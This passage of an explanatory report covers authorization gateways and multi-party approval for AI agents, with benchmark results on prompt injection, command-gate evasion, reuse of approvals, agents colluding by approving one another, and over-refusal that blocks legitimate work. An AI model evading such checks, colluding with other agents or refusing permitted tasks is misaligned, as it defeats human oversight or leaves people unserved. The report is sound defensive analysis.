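Rules on arguments can block legitimate work directly. *aiAuthZ* includes a test on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, the benchmark from the AgentCap experiment. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked seven calls that served the attackers and one legitimate payment to a new payee. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% on both models. One blocked payment lowers the rate by 20 percentage points only if there were about five ordinary tasks, so the 80% is very rough. The error was predictable, because a list of known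 payees always blocks the first payment to a new one. The shop would have the same problem if it let its assistant email only people it had written to before.

The two models in that test, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had resisted all the planted instructions without a gateway, so on this measure the gateway had no benefit to offset its drawbacks. This is a reason to be cautious about justifying a gateway with attack rates from older models. It is weaker evidence that gateways have become unnecessary, because the test used one published style of attack and only 20 combinations of task and attack per condition. The seven blocked calls also show that the models were not immune.

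Palumbo and colleagues measured the trade-off on a much larger scale, although with an old model, GPT-4o. They ran 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 949 attacks, five times each. In every condition in the table below, the agent program repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added control | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
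|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Allowlist of tools, chosen by a model for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Forge, with rules on where an action and its arguments came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Forge, with no consequential action after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The tool allowlist accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks and lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by about ten percentage points. The rules on arguments lowered it by about twice as much. The strictest policy left the agent unable to finish two in three ordinary tasks and had no clear security benefit, since the difference between attack success rates of 0.9% and 0.6% is about as large as the usual variation between repetitions.

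The benchmark also counts some attacks as successful when the model only attempts the harmful call. After Palumbo and colleagues excluded attempts that Forge had fully blocked, 0.2% and 0.3% of attacks still counted as successful. These attacks concerned the agent's written answer, which Forge did not check in this test.

Software enforces the allowlist in the second row, but a language model writes a new list for each user request, so the same request might not always produce the same list. A company that wants a deterministic control would have to fix the list in advance, and the AgentDojo figures don't show how a fixed list would have performed.

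### When a refusal helps the agent

In the results so far, the rules have mostly reduced the amount of work the agent completed, but on other tasks they increased it. The clearest example of an increase is the airline part of τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer and another plays a customer-service agent. It checks whether the database is correct at the end.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, explain how this can happen. The benchmark's airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's written policy forbids it. When GPT-4o mini cancelled a booking that it should have left alone, the tool reported success even though the database was wrong and the task had failed. Silent failures like this made up 78% of the failures they observed. If a check blocks the cancellation and returns a reason, the database stays intact and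 the agent can try something else.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four such checks, which tested whether a booking qualified for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the number of passengers stayed the same, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it. Over 50 tasks with five runs each, the success rate rose from 29.6% without the checks to 42.0% with them. The 95% interval for the gain was wide, from 4.0 to 21.2 points, but a repetition with 15 new runs per task gave nearly the same result, with a rise from 30.8% to 43.1%.

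Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something, as expected if the checks caused it. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five runs with the checks, up from 8% without them.

Reddy and colleagues then compared every blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution, using the four checks and a fifth that they had left out of the main test. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls and was right every time. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, 40 of which the correct solution needed. The cancellation check was also the only one whose removal lowered the success rate, so it produced almost all of the gain.

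The study has some gaps. Reddy and colleagues used the same tasks to write the rules and to test them. They didn't try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt. They also didn't separate the effect of the block from that of the explanation that came with it, which is a kind of instruction because it tells the agent what it did wrong.

Palumbo and colleagues wrote their own, much longer set of rules for the same benchmark and tested three stronger models. Average success on the airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. Both teams tested GPT-5.2 and found similar gains, from 63.0% to 77.5% with Forge and from 61.2% to 71.6% with the four checks. Reddy and colleagues call their own GPT-5.2 result only suggestive because they didn't repeat it. A similar gain from separately written rules makes it more credible, even though the set-ups differed in other ways, including the model that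 played the customer.

However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. This was probably chance, because Forge blocked its actions on only two of the 50 tasks.

Such checks add little in the benchmark's retail tasks, where many of the tools already refuse forbidden changes. Forge raised average success there by about one point, from 86.3% to 87.4%. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with a set of checks by Reddy and colleagues. The drop is again within the range of chance, and they attribute most of it to a coding error that blocked corrected second attempts. A company that controls its own tools may therefore do better to build the rule into the tool. If issue_refund itself rejects any amount above the price of the order, a gateway that repeats the check adds little to task success.

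An agent also has to recover from a refusal. With Forge, at least one refusal occurred in 68 of 600 airline runs, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68. In retail, it completed the task in 108 of the 131 runs with a refusal. But in one airline task in the study by Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times, leaving the customer unserved although the forbidden change was prevented.

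### Delay

Checking a call takes very little time. The studies timed different things, so the following figures are only a rough guide.

| System | What the test timed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Uppala's proxy | Preparing the filtered list of tools, on one machine | 1.5 ms (median) |
| Open Agent Passport | One decision on APort's servers, without the journey over the network | 53 ms (median) |
| Open Agent Passport | One decision on the local machine | 174 ms (median) |
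| *aiAuthZ* | One decision | 0.03 ms at most |
| Forge | One decision, as timed by the agent program, with 32 agents at work | 0.7 ms (median) |

The local version of the Open Agent Passport is slower than the remote one because it starts a separate Python process for each decision. But model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds in the *aiAuthZ* test, so any of these delays is hard to notice. None of the tests measured a busy production service, where networks and queues add further delays.

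Refusals add more time than checks because the model has to respond to them. In the email experiment by Palumbo and colleagues, the average scenario took 5.3 seconds without Forge and between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds with it, depending on the policy. In the drug-safety experiment, the agents often tried to query the labels, received a refusal, registered and tried again. The average trial rose from 59 to 67 seconds, and the model fee from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. On the airline tasks, where refusals were rarer, the average run rose from 67 to 71 seconds.

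Uppala estimates that a written allowlist for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request. Hiding tools shortens the request instead, so with a large collection of tools, this may offset some of the delay the gateway adds.

### Writing and checking the rules

People have to write the policy, which is likely to be the largest cost for a company with complicated rules. Uppala's proxy needed a tag for each of 507 tools and a file stating which roles may use which tags. Palumbo and colleagues turned the airline and retail policies in τ²-Bench, each hundreds of lines of ordinary English, into several dozen formal rules per domain. The airline cancellation rule alone has to cover business-class tickets, flights the airline cancelled, insurance claims for illness or bad weather, bookings less than 24 hours old and journeys that have already begun.

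A language model can draft such rules, but it may leave out a clause or invent one. Palumbo and colleagues therefore recommend checking, before anyone relies on the rules, that every requirement in the English text has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. Software can also search the rules for contradictions and redundancies, but it cannot supply a condition that the company forgot to write down.

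The baggage check seemed plausible but performed badly. Reddy and colleagues discovered this by comparing its refusals with the benchmark's correct solutions. A real company doesn't have such solutions, so the shop would need staff to review a sample of blocked calls, ideally during a log-only trial.

A company would also have to repeat the exercise after changing the model, because models propose different calls and recover differently from a refusal. When Reddy and colleagues moved their four checks from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.2, the overall success rate rose, but success fell on three tasks in which the checks had blocked something. So the company can't assume that the same rules will reduce task success by the same amount with a new model.

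Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the proposed call and the current records, so it doesn't cover policies that require judgement. A program can establish that a customer ordered the kettle 31 days ago, past the 30-day limit, but the shop would normally want a person to decide whether to make an exception because the customer was in hospital.

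## How does multi-party approval of an action work?

Some decisions don't suit a fixed rule, such as whether to refund a customer who missed the deadline because of a hospital stay. Other calls satisfy every rule but involve so much money that the shop wants people to review them before it pays. In both cases, the gateway can hold the call until someone approves it. For refunds above $1,000, the shop requires two approvers.

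### Separation of duties

Requiring two people means that a fraud needs an accomplice, because the person who requests a payment cannot also approve it. This principle, called separation of duties, is older than computing, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces it to accounting. David Clark and David Wilson made it a central idea of computer security in 1987, when they compared commercial and military security policies. Anderson's panel had worked on keeping military secrets from people without clearance. Clark and Wilson argued that companies worry more about fraud and error, and that splitting a transaction among several employees is one of the main defences.

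The principle has two entries in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that US federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. Under entry AC-5, an organisation writes down which duties it needs to keep apart and sets access permissions accordingly. STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, which reprints the entry, gives an example: people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit. In the shop, whoever can edit the gateway's allowlist should therefore not be able to edit its log.

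Entry AC-3(2), reprinted in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, is closer to what a gateway does. It requires two authorised individuals to approve certain commands before they run. NIST leaves the list of commands blank, so each organisation decides which actions are dangerous enough to need two approvals. NIST also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and warns organisations to consider what happens when public safety depends on an immediate response. A related NIST requirement, in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, calls for dual authorization of critical operations that affect controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not secret.

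Multi-party approval assumes that two people are much less likely to conspire than one person is to misbehave alone. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a standard for state agencies, states this assumption. It requires agencies too small to divide the work to compensate with measures such as closer auditing.

The European Union's AI Act applies a two-person rule to one narrow use of AI, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Under Article 14(5), which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, an organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, for example, two members of staff must each confirm the match before anyone turns the visitor away. The text published by the law firm Mishcon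 de Reya includes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rule is also less strict than separation of duties in accounting. The act's preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, whereas a company would not normally count an employee who requests a payment as one of its approvers.

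### A $4,000 refund

Suppose a café buys a $4,000 espresso machine under order 6120, then writes to the shop that it arrived with a cracked boiler. Three people at the shop can approve large refunds: Maya and Omar, who manage customer support, and Lena, who runs finance.

1. The assistant reads the order and proposes a call to issue_refund with the order number 6120 and the amount 4000.
2. The gateway compares the amount with $1,000 and holds the call. It stores the exact arguments, reserves the money against the day's refund cap and returns a "pending" message to the agent, which can then tell the café that the refund is under review.
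3. The gateway notifies Maya, Omar and Lena. The notice contains the stored arguments, the price from the order record, the café's photograph of the boiler and a deadline 24 hours away.
4. Maya approves at 10:20 and Lena at 11:45, each from her own account.
5. The gateway confirms that both approvals match the stored call and that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime. It marks the approval as used and runs the call.
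6. The gateway records the request, the policy version, both decisions with their times, and the outcome.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a system for changing cloud servers that is built around much the same sequence. An action counts as incomplete until its record is safely stored, and the system also records the requests it refuses. The record includes every individual decision, even objections that a majority overrode, so a reviewer can later tell a contested approval from a unanimous one.

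Entries in this record can be lost when several processes write to it at once. Jing's log lost 9.7% of entries with two writers and 31.3% with eight, without an error message. A lock that let only one process write at a time stopped the loss, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

### The quorum rule

Requiring "two approvers" still leaves the shop to decide some cases, such as what happens if Lena says no after Maya and Omar have said yes, or if only one person answers. A rule from He and Yu covers such cases, where k is the number of approvals required and r is the number of rejections that ends the request. Some approvers may also hold a veto.

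- Reject if a veto holder rejects, or if there are at least r rejections.
- Approve if no veto holder rejects, there are fewer than r rejections, and there are at least k approvals.
- Escalate in every other case, which means passing the request to someone else.

In He and Yu's system, a policy can also require approvals from particular classes of approver, and the system rejects or escalates a request if a required class is missing. The shop sets k and r to 2, requires Lena's approval and gives her a veto. Unresolved requests go to Ruth, the owner.

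| Maya | Omar | Lena | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | No answer | Approves | Run the refund |
| Approves | Approves | Rejects | Reject |
| Rejects | Rejects | Approves | Reject |
| Approves | Approves | No answer by the deadline | Escalate to Ruth |
| Approves | No answer | No answer by the deadline | Escalate to Ruth |

Lena's veto makes her rejection final, which requiring her approval would not do on its own. Without the veto, her rejection would leave the request one approval short and send it to Ruth, who might approve it.

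He and Yu's formula assumes that every approver has answered or abstained. This suits their prototype, where most approvers are programs that respond within milliseconds. People may take hours, so the shop needs a "pending" state. The shop must also decide whether the gateway runs a refund as soon as the second approval arrives or waits for everyone with a veto. If the gateway doesn't wait, a veto that arrives ten minutes later can't stop the refund.

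The deadline needs a default outcome too. In Jing's system, silence counts as a rejection, and the log doesn't attribute it to any individual. The same rule is a sensible last resort for the shop. If Ruth doesn't answer within another day, the refund lapses and the café's case goes back to support.

The escalation path can bypass the quorum. If Ruth may approve an escalated refund alone, anyone who controls her account can wait for the deadline and approve the refund without a second person. The shop should let Ruth replace one missing approver but still require another approval. Similarly, according to He and Yu, an organisation may change its approval requirements for an urgent action, but it must still limit the permission to that action, record it and review it afterwards.

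Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, have a measure for this weakness. They define the authority cut as the size of the smallest group of approvers that can satisfy the policy:

authority cut = min |Q|, over all groups Q whose approval is sufficient

The cut is two for refunds that Maya and Lena or Omar and Lena approve. It falls to one if Ruth can decide alone.

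The cut is a useful check on a policy, but it doesn't give the probability of a breach. Suppose that each approver independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest or having a stolen account. With n eligible approvers and no required roles or vetoes, the chance that at least two are compromised is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

| Rule | Authority cut | Chance that enough approvers are compromised |
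|---|---|---|
| One named approver | 1 | 1% |
| Two of two | 2 | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 2 | 0.03% |
| Two of ten | 2 | 0.43% |

The 1% is invented, but the pattern holds for any small figure. Each extra eligible approver makes it easier to get a decision during holidays but creates more pairs that could approve a fraudulent refund. Requiring a particular role limits this risk, because a thief with Maya's and Omar's accounts still needs Lena's.

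### Counting people instead of accounts

The low percentages for two approvers hold only if the approvals come from separate people. A gateway can count accounts, and Zhu and colleagues' rule counts repeated signatures from one account only once. But if Omar approves from both his manager-level account and an old test account, the gateway counts two approvers.

The gateway therefore depends on whoever issues the accounts. Open Security Architecture notes that NIST's catalogue relies partly on its account management and identity controls to enforce separation of duties. The shop should link each approver's account to one employee in its staff records, require a personal security key or similar device at sign-in, and remove accounts when people leave. It also has to watch the administrator who can reset passwords, since that person could sign in as Maya and then as Lena.

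The gateway must also prevent the requester from approving the action, which is harder when an AI agent makes the call. The assistant's account calls issue_refund, so a rule that callers may not approve their own calls excludes nobody on the staff. If Maya typed the café's complaint into the assistant after a phone call, she is the requester and someone else should approve the refund. As with Ana's order, her identity has to come from her sign-in session, and the gateway has to carry it with the request.

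In a common design, each approver signs the request with a private key, and a program checks and counts the signatures. An attacker who takes over that program could report a quorum that never existed, unless the refund tool checks the individual signatures itself. A threshold signature also removes this risk. The approvers hold shares of a single key, and any k of them, but no fewer, can jointly produce a valid signature. The refund tool then checks only that one signature. The idea is related to secret sharing, which Adi Shamir described in 1979.

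Depending on the scheme, a finished threshold signature may not show which k people took part, so the log has to record that separately. A plain threshold also enforces only the number of signers, so requiring a specific role like Lena's takes a further arrangement, such as a separate key for finance. If two shares are on the same laptop, someone who steals it can use both.

### Agents that approve one another

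A company might let AI agents approve actions because they can respond immediately at any hour. Jing cites Microsoft's advice on agents, which gives a financial services example in which one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it. The prototype by He and Yu uses six automated evaluators and one route to a human. A high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three classes of evaluator, and the automated evaluators can supply all four without a human. Decisions took 58 milliseconds on average, excluding any time a person would need.

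In a test with 10,000 simulated requests, the prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones. A single policy check, used for comparison, let 336 through, mostly because its information was out of date or incomplete. He and Yu also tested the prototype on 200 cases with malformed evaluator output. The full rule stopped all 200, while approval by a single evaluator would have let 61 proceed. He and Yu designed both the rules and the faults, so the test shows that the system applied its rules correctly and that several different checks can catch errors that one would miss.

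They caution that evaluators that share a data source or tend to fail in the same way protect less than the same number of independent evaluators would. In the shop, a "finance agent" might run on the same model as the assistant and read the same delivery note. If hidden text in that note manipulates one, it may well manipulate both. In the extreme case, where the second agent always fails when the first one does, the chance that both fail is 1% rather than the 0.01% in the table.

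Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that although people cannot approve their own requests, agents can "by routing through each other". If the assistant can write the finance agent's instructions or start a new copy of it, the two are effectively one party, even if they sign with different keys. For approvals to be separate, someone outside both agents has to control the finance agent's instructions and credentials, and the finance agent has to get its evidence from the original records. Using a different model reduces the chance of a shared mistake but does not guarantee independence. For a large refund, it is simpler to require approval from at least one person.

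### A valid quorum and a false claim

Even two honest, separate approvers may be wrong about the facts. Zhu and colleagues separate the validity of an approval from the truth of the claim behind it. In their example, an agent handles a $100 expense claim with a message that the expense has been approved. The payment tool accepts the approval if it meets three conditions:

- It covers this exact claim and action.
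- It is recent enough.
- It carries signatures from a sufficient group of approvers.

None of the conditions refers to whether the company's records really show the expense as approved.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with 80 simulated tasks and 960 calls to Llama 4 Maverick. Each task had two versions with the same message, but the claim was true in one and false in the other. The policy required a single signer, two named signers or any two of three. The experimenters also varied how many signers an attacker controlled.

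| Policy | False claims acted on, too few signers compromised | False claims acted on, enough signers compromised | True claims acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single signer | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two named signers | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two of three | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With enough compromised signers, the approval was valid, so the tool accepted it and the false claim went through every time. This follows from the rule and would also happen in a real payment system. It is less clear what the experiment shows about models, because the perfect scores come from a model selected partly for its behavior. Zhu and colleagues also piloted Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super but excluded them because they did not behave as the experiment required, even though their answers had the right format.

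Llama did much worse in a separate experiment, requesting the protected action in 54.2% of trials with an invalid approval. Nemotron did so in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude in none. The tool blocked all these requests, again by design. A model that doesn't follow the approval rules therefore does no harm as long as the tool enforces them.

An overcautious model can cause the opposite problem. In an earlier experiment with a two-of-three rule, Claude went ahead with only 0.8% of the actions whose claims were true. The shop can avoid this by having the gateway run the stored call once Maya and Lena approve it, instead of asking the model to propose the refund again.

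To reduce the risk of approving a false claim, the shop has to give its approvers evidence that the requester didn't write. The order record confirms only the price, so the shop could also wait to release the refund until its warehouse has scanned the returned machine. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining approvals with independent checks of this kind but haven't tested the combination. Approvers might still not notice a bad request in the evidence they receive.

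### One approval for one exact call

The call could change between Maya's approval and the refund. The assistant might correct an order number, a software fault might alter the amount, or someone might tamper with the request. If the gateway recorded only that Maya had approved "the café's refund", it couldn't check whether her approval still applied.

A digest ties a bound approval to one exact call. It is a short code computed from the call's bytes, and any change to those bytes produces a different digest. The gateway computes the digest when it holds the call, attaches it to each approval, and computes it again just before the call runs. If the assistant later submits a refund of $4,900 instead of the approved amount, the digests don't match and the gateway refuses the call.

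*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) sets out detailed requirements for this step. Every value that matters must be fixed before approval, so nobody can approve a refund and leave the amount until later. The program must also convert each call to one standard form before it computes the digest. Otherwise 4000 and 4000.00 would produce different digests for the same amount.

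The digest protects Maya only if she saw the call that the gateway stored. Suppose the assistant writes her the summary "refund for a broken kettle, $89", but the stored call contains the amount 4000. She would approve the refund based on the summary, and the digest check would pass even though she never saw the stored amount. The approval screen should therefore take the order number and amount directly from the stored call. The assistant's explanation may appear beside them, labeled as the assistant's.

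European Union rules for electronic payments, which have applied since 2019, use the same idea. When a customer confirms an online transfer, the bank must show the amount and the payee, and the confirmation code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code is no longer valid. The shop's approvals go a little further and cover every argument in the call, which matters for send_email because the text may be as sensitive as the recipient.

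An approval should also work only once. In Wu and colleagues' design, an approved call receives a grant, a permission to run that call. Using the grant changes its state from "issued" to "consumed", and an expired, revoked or consumed grant never becomes valid again. As with the refund cap, the check and the update have to happen as a single step, or two simultaneous calls could both pass. Wu and colleagues tested this with 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, repeated the test 100 times, and found that exactly one attempt succeeded each time.

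They ran that test on a small demonstration with one kind of transfer and a store in a single computer's memory, and they don't claim it is ready for production. A consumed grant doesn't prove that the refund arrived. If the connection to the payment service drops, the gateway should check the refund's status with the service, or repeat the call under the same idempotency key, before it requests another approval from Maya and Lena.

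Binding an approval to a specific action works only if the agent has no other permission to perform the action. In He and Yu's system, an approval creates a temporary credential for one action on one server, typically valid for five minutes if the action is destructive. When He and Yu removed these credentials and let the agent keep its usual broad access, all 300 attempted deviations from the approved action became possible, even though the approval records were still in order.

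### Jing's benchmark

Jing tested how much such measures contribute to the security of an agent that can run commands on a Windows computer. The system has a gate that allows, denies or holds each command, and a separate program that runs the approved ones. Jing fixed the benchmark's 313 cases before evaluating any version of the system. They include 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous commands, 122 attempts to get round the gate's rules and 31 attacks on the approvals themselves. The remaining 32 simulate faults such as a missing policy file.

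Each attack success rate below is based on 117 attempts to get round the rules. Jing excluded another five attempts that could not have run even without a gate. The denial rates are based on the 54 ordinary tasks.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| Commands run directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full system with approvals and a log | 30.8% | 0% |
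| Full system, plus a check of the exact bytes before running | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, comes entirely from the sandbox, which makes the operating system restrict where a program may write or delete files. Approval does not contribute to this drop, and Jing warns that crediting the approval system with the final figure would overstate what it does.

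The exact-byte check did not change the attack rate in the table because it addresses a different problem. It raised the share of the 31 attacks on approvals that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. An early version tied each approval to the description of an action instead of the file that would run. In two of seven trials, a file altered after approval deleted a decoy. After Jing corrected this, the altered file did not run in any of the seven trials.

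Another early version blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval valid for a single use raised this to 100%. Jing found both faults by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them. The reuse fault was especially easy to overlook because each decision looked normal in the log.

The sandbox also caused all the denials of ordinary work. It refused six of the 54 tasks, mostly because the gate's list of permitted folders was wider than the sandbox's. Jing's raw figure was 11 tasks, or 20.4%, but five of those refusals came from an error in the simulation, which treated reading a file as writing to it.

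That simulation is the main weakness of the 7.7% figure. Jing predicted the sandbox's behavior for the full benchmark, then ran part of the benchmark in the real sandbox. Five of the 66 attacks that gave a usable result there took effect, or 7.6%. The two percentages are close, but the simulation had not predicted that any of those five attacks would succeed. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted area. Removing the sandbox let 45 of 88 previously tested commands run and stopped none that had run before, which supports the sandbox's importance. Still, Jing built the system, wrote the attacks and ran everything on one computer, and the tests did not cover agents that collude.

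No person approved or refused anything in the benchmark. Jing counted every command that the gate held for approval as if it had run, assuming that an agent might approve its own request. This scores the gate cautiously, but it distorts a comparison with three models that had only a written instruction to seek approval before dangerous actions. The models were counted as permitting 78.1% of the dangerous commands, but that figure includes cases in which a model asked for approval, as instructed.

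## Does a second approver catch more mistakes?

A second approver makes fraud harder but may not catch an honest mistake. For example, both approvers may accept a $4,000 refund request for an espresso machine that works. How often this happens depends on how many bad requests each approver misses and whether they miss the same ones.

### Reviewers who err independently

Suppose each reviewer approves 20% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones, and one person's errors are unrelated to another's. If two reviewers must both approve, a bad request gets through only when both miss it:

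0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

If any two of three reviewers are enough, it gets through when exactly two miss it or when all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

The same method gives the share of good requests that each rule refuses.

| Rule | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Two of two | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |

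Requiring approval from both of two reviewers is the strictest rule because one refusal stops the request, but it nearly doubles the number of wrongly refused customers. Requiring approval from two of three reviewers improves on a single reviewer in both columns, but it takes a third person's time.

However, a two-of-three rule approves more bad requests than a single reviewer would if each reviewer misses more than half of them. At a miss rate of 55%, for example, the rule approves 57.5% of bad requests.

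### Reviewers who miss the same requests

Let p be each reviewer's miss rate and ρ the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same requests). The chance that both miss a bad request is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%. If Maya misses a bad request, Lena's chance of missing it too is 60%, not 20%. Adding the second reviewer still cuts the miss rate from 20% to 12%, but that is only half the reduction they would achieve if their errors were independent.

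Several things can make Maya and Lena more likely to miss the same mistake. A misleading summary on the approval screen may mislead both of them. If the same manager trained them, both may have learned to skip the serial number. Lena may defer to Maya, who knows the customer, or not open the photograph because she sees that Maya has approved. Maya may look less closely because she expects Lena to check.

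Some requests are also harder to judge than others, so people tend to make mistakes on the same ones even if they never speak to each other. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

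If half of the shop's bad requests were as hard as the first task and half as easy as the second, a single reviewer would miss 58.5% of them. Two reviewers would both miss 34% if their errors were independent, but here they would both miss 45%, because they would nearly always fail together on the hard half. That is a correlation of 0.46 between their errors. The example uses the hardest and easiest of six tasks, with about a dozen attempts at each, so it probably exaggerates the correlation. But it shows that keeping reviewers apart cannot make their errors fully independent.

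### How often people notice a harmful request

People who face many approval prompts may start to click "approve" without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. The largest published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than permission prompts, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

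A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people miss harmful requests. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. A user who refuses all of those and 2% of the rest approves about 97% of requests. A user who refuses 3% at random has the same approval rate but approves 97% of the harmful requests.

Anthropic measured misses directly by paying 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If two such reviewers erred independently and both had to approve, about 75% of the dangerous commands would still get through.

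Anthropic published the result while replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had a commercial reason to show that the prompts work badly. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, since they worked in a test environment. But ordinary users often avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear.

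How many mistakes an approver catches depends heavily on what the approval prompt shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

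Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

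By these figures, two independent reviewers who see the short description and must both approve would let through 30% of bad requests and refuse 16% of good ones. One reviewer with the last screen did better on both counts, in about the same total time. So the shop may gain more from improving the approval screen than from adding Lena. The study had only 20 people per screen, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the improvement from the first row to the last is much larger.

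People outside the software industry also approve many actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through a day with 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, because users may welcome an action they didn't request. For example, 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

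Noticing that an attacker has compromised an agent is harder still. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that had been secretly compromised. Among those who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% reported anything unusual. Even among those who got an alert that interrupted them at suspicious moments, only 25.0% did. The paper gives conflicting sizes for these groups, so the improvement is approximate.

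### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have much longer experience of this problem, and many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies of the practice, only three of them randomised trials. According to a summary of the same title by AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government patient-safety service, three of the 13 studies were of high quality, and only one of those found fewer errors with a double check.

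*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second nurse stopped 29% of the errors that got past the first and missed the other 71%, far more than the 20% in the arithmetic above.

A likely reason is that the second check is seldom independent. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in hospital. Nurses nearly always made the required double checks, but most were "primed", meaning the first nurse's answer influenced the second nurse. Primed checks did not measurably reduce errors compared with single checks, and each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

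Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors when nurses made a second check that the rules didn't require. Perhaps nurses who choose to check do it properly. Those nurses, or the situations in which they asked for help, may also have differed in other ways.

Drawing on observation in children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* explains how a check becomes a formality. The rules required two signatures, staff were short of time, and the medicines were familiar. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had been the same for three shifts. In a simulation with opioids, *Opioid Room of Horrors* found that participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

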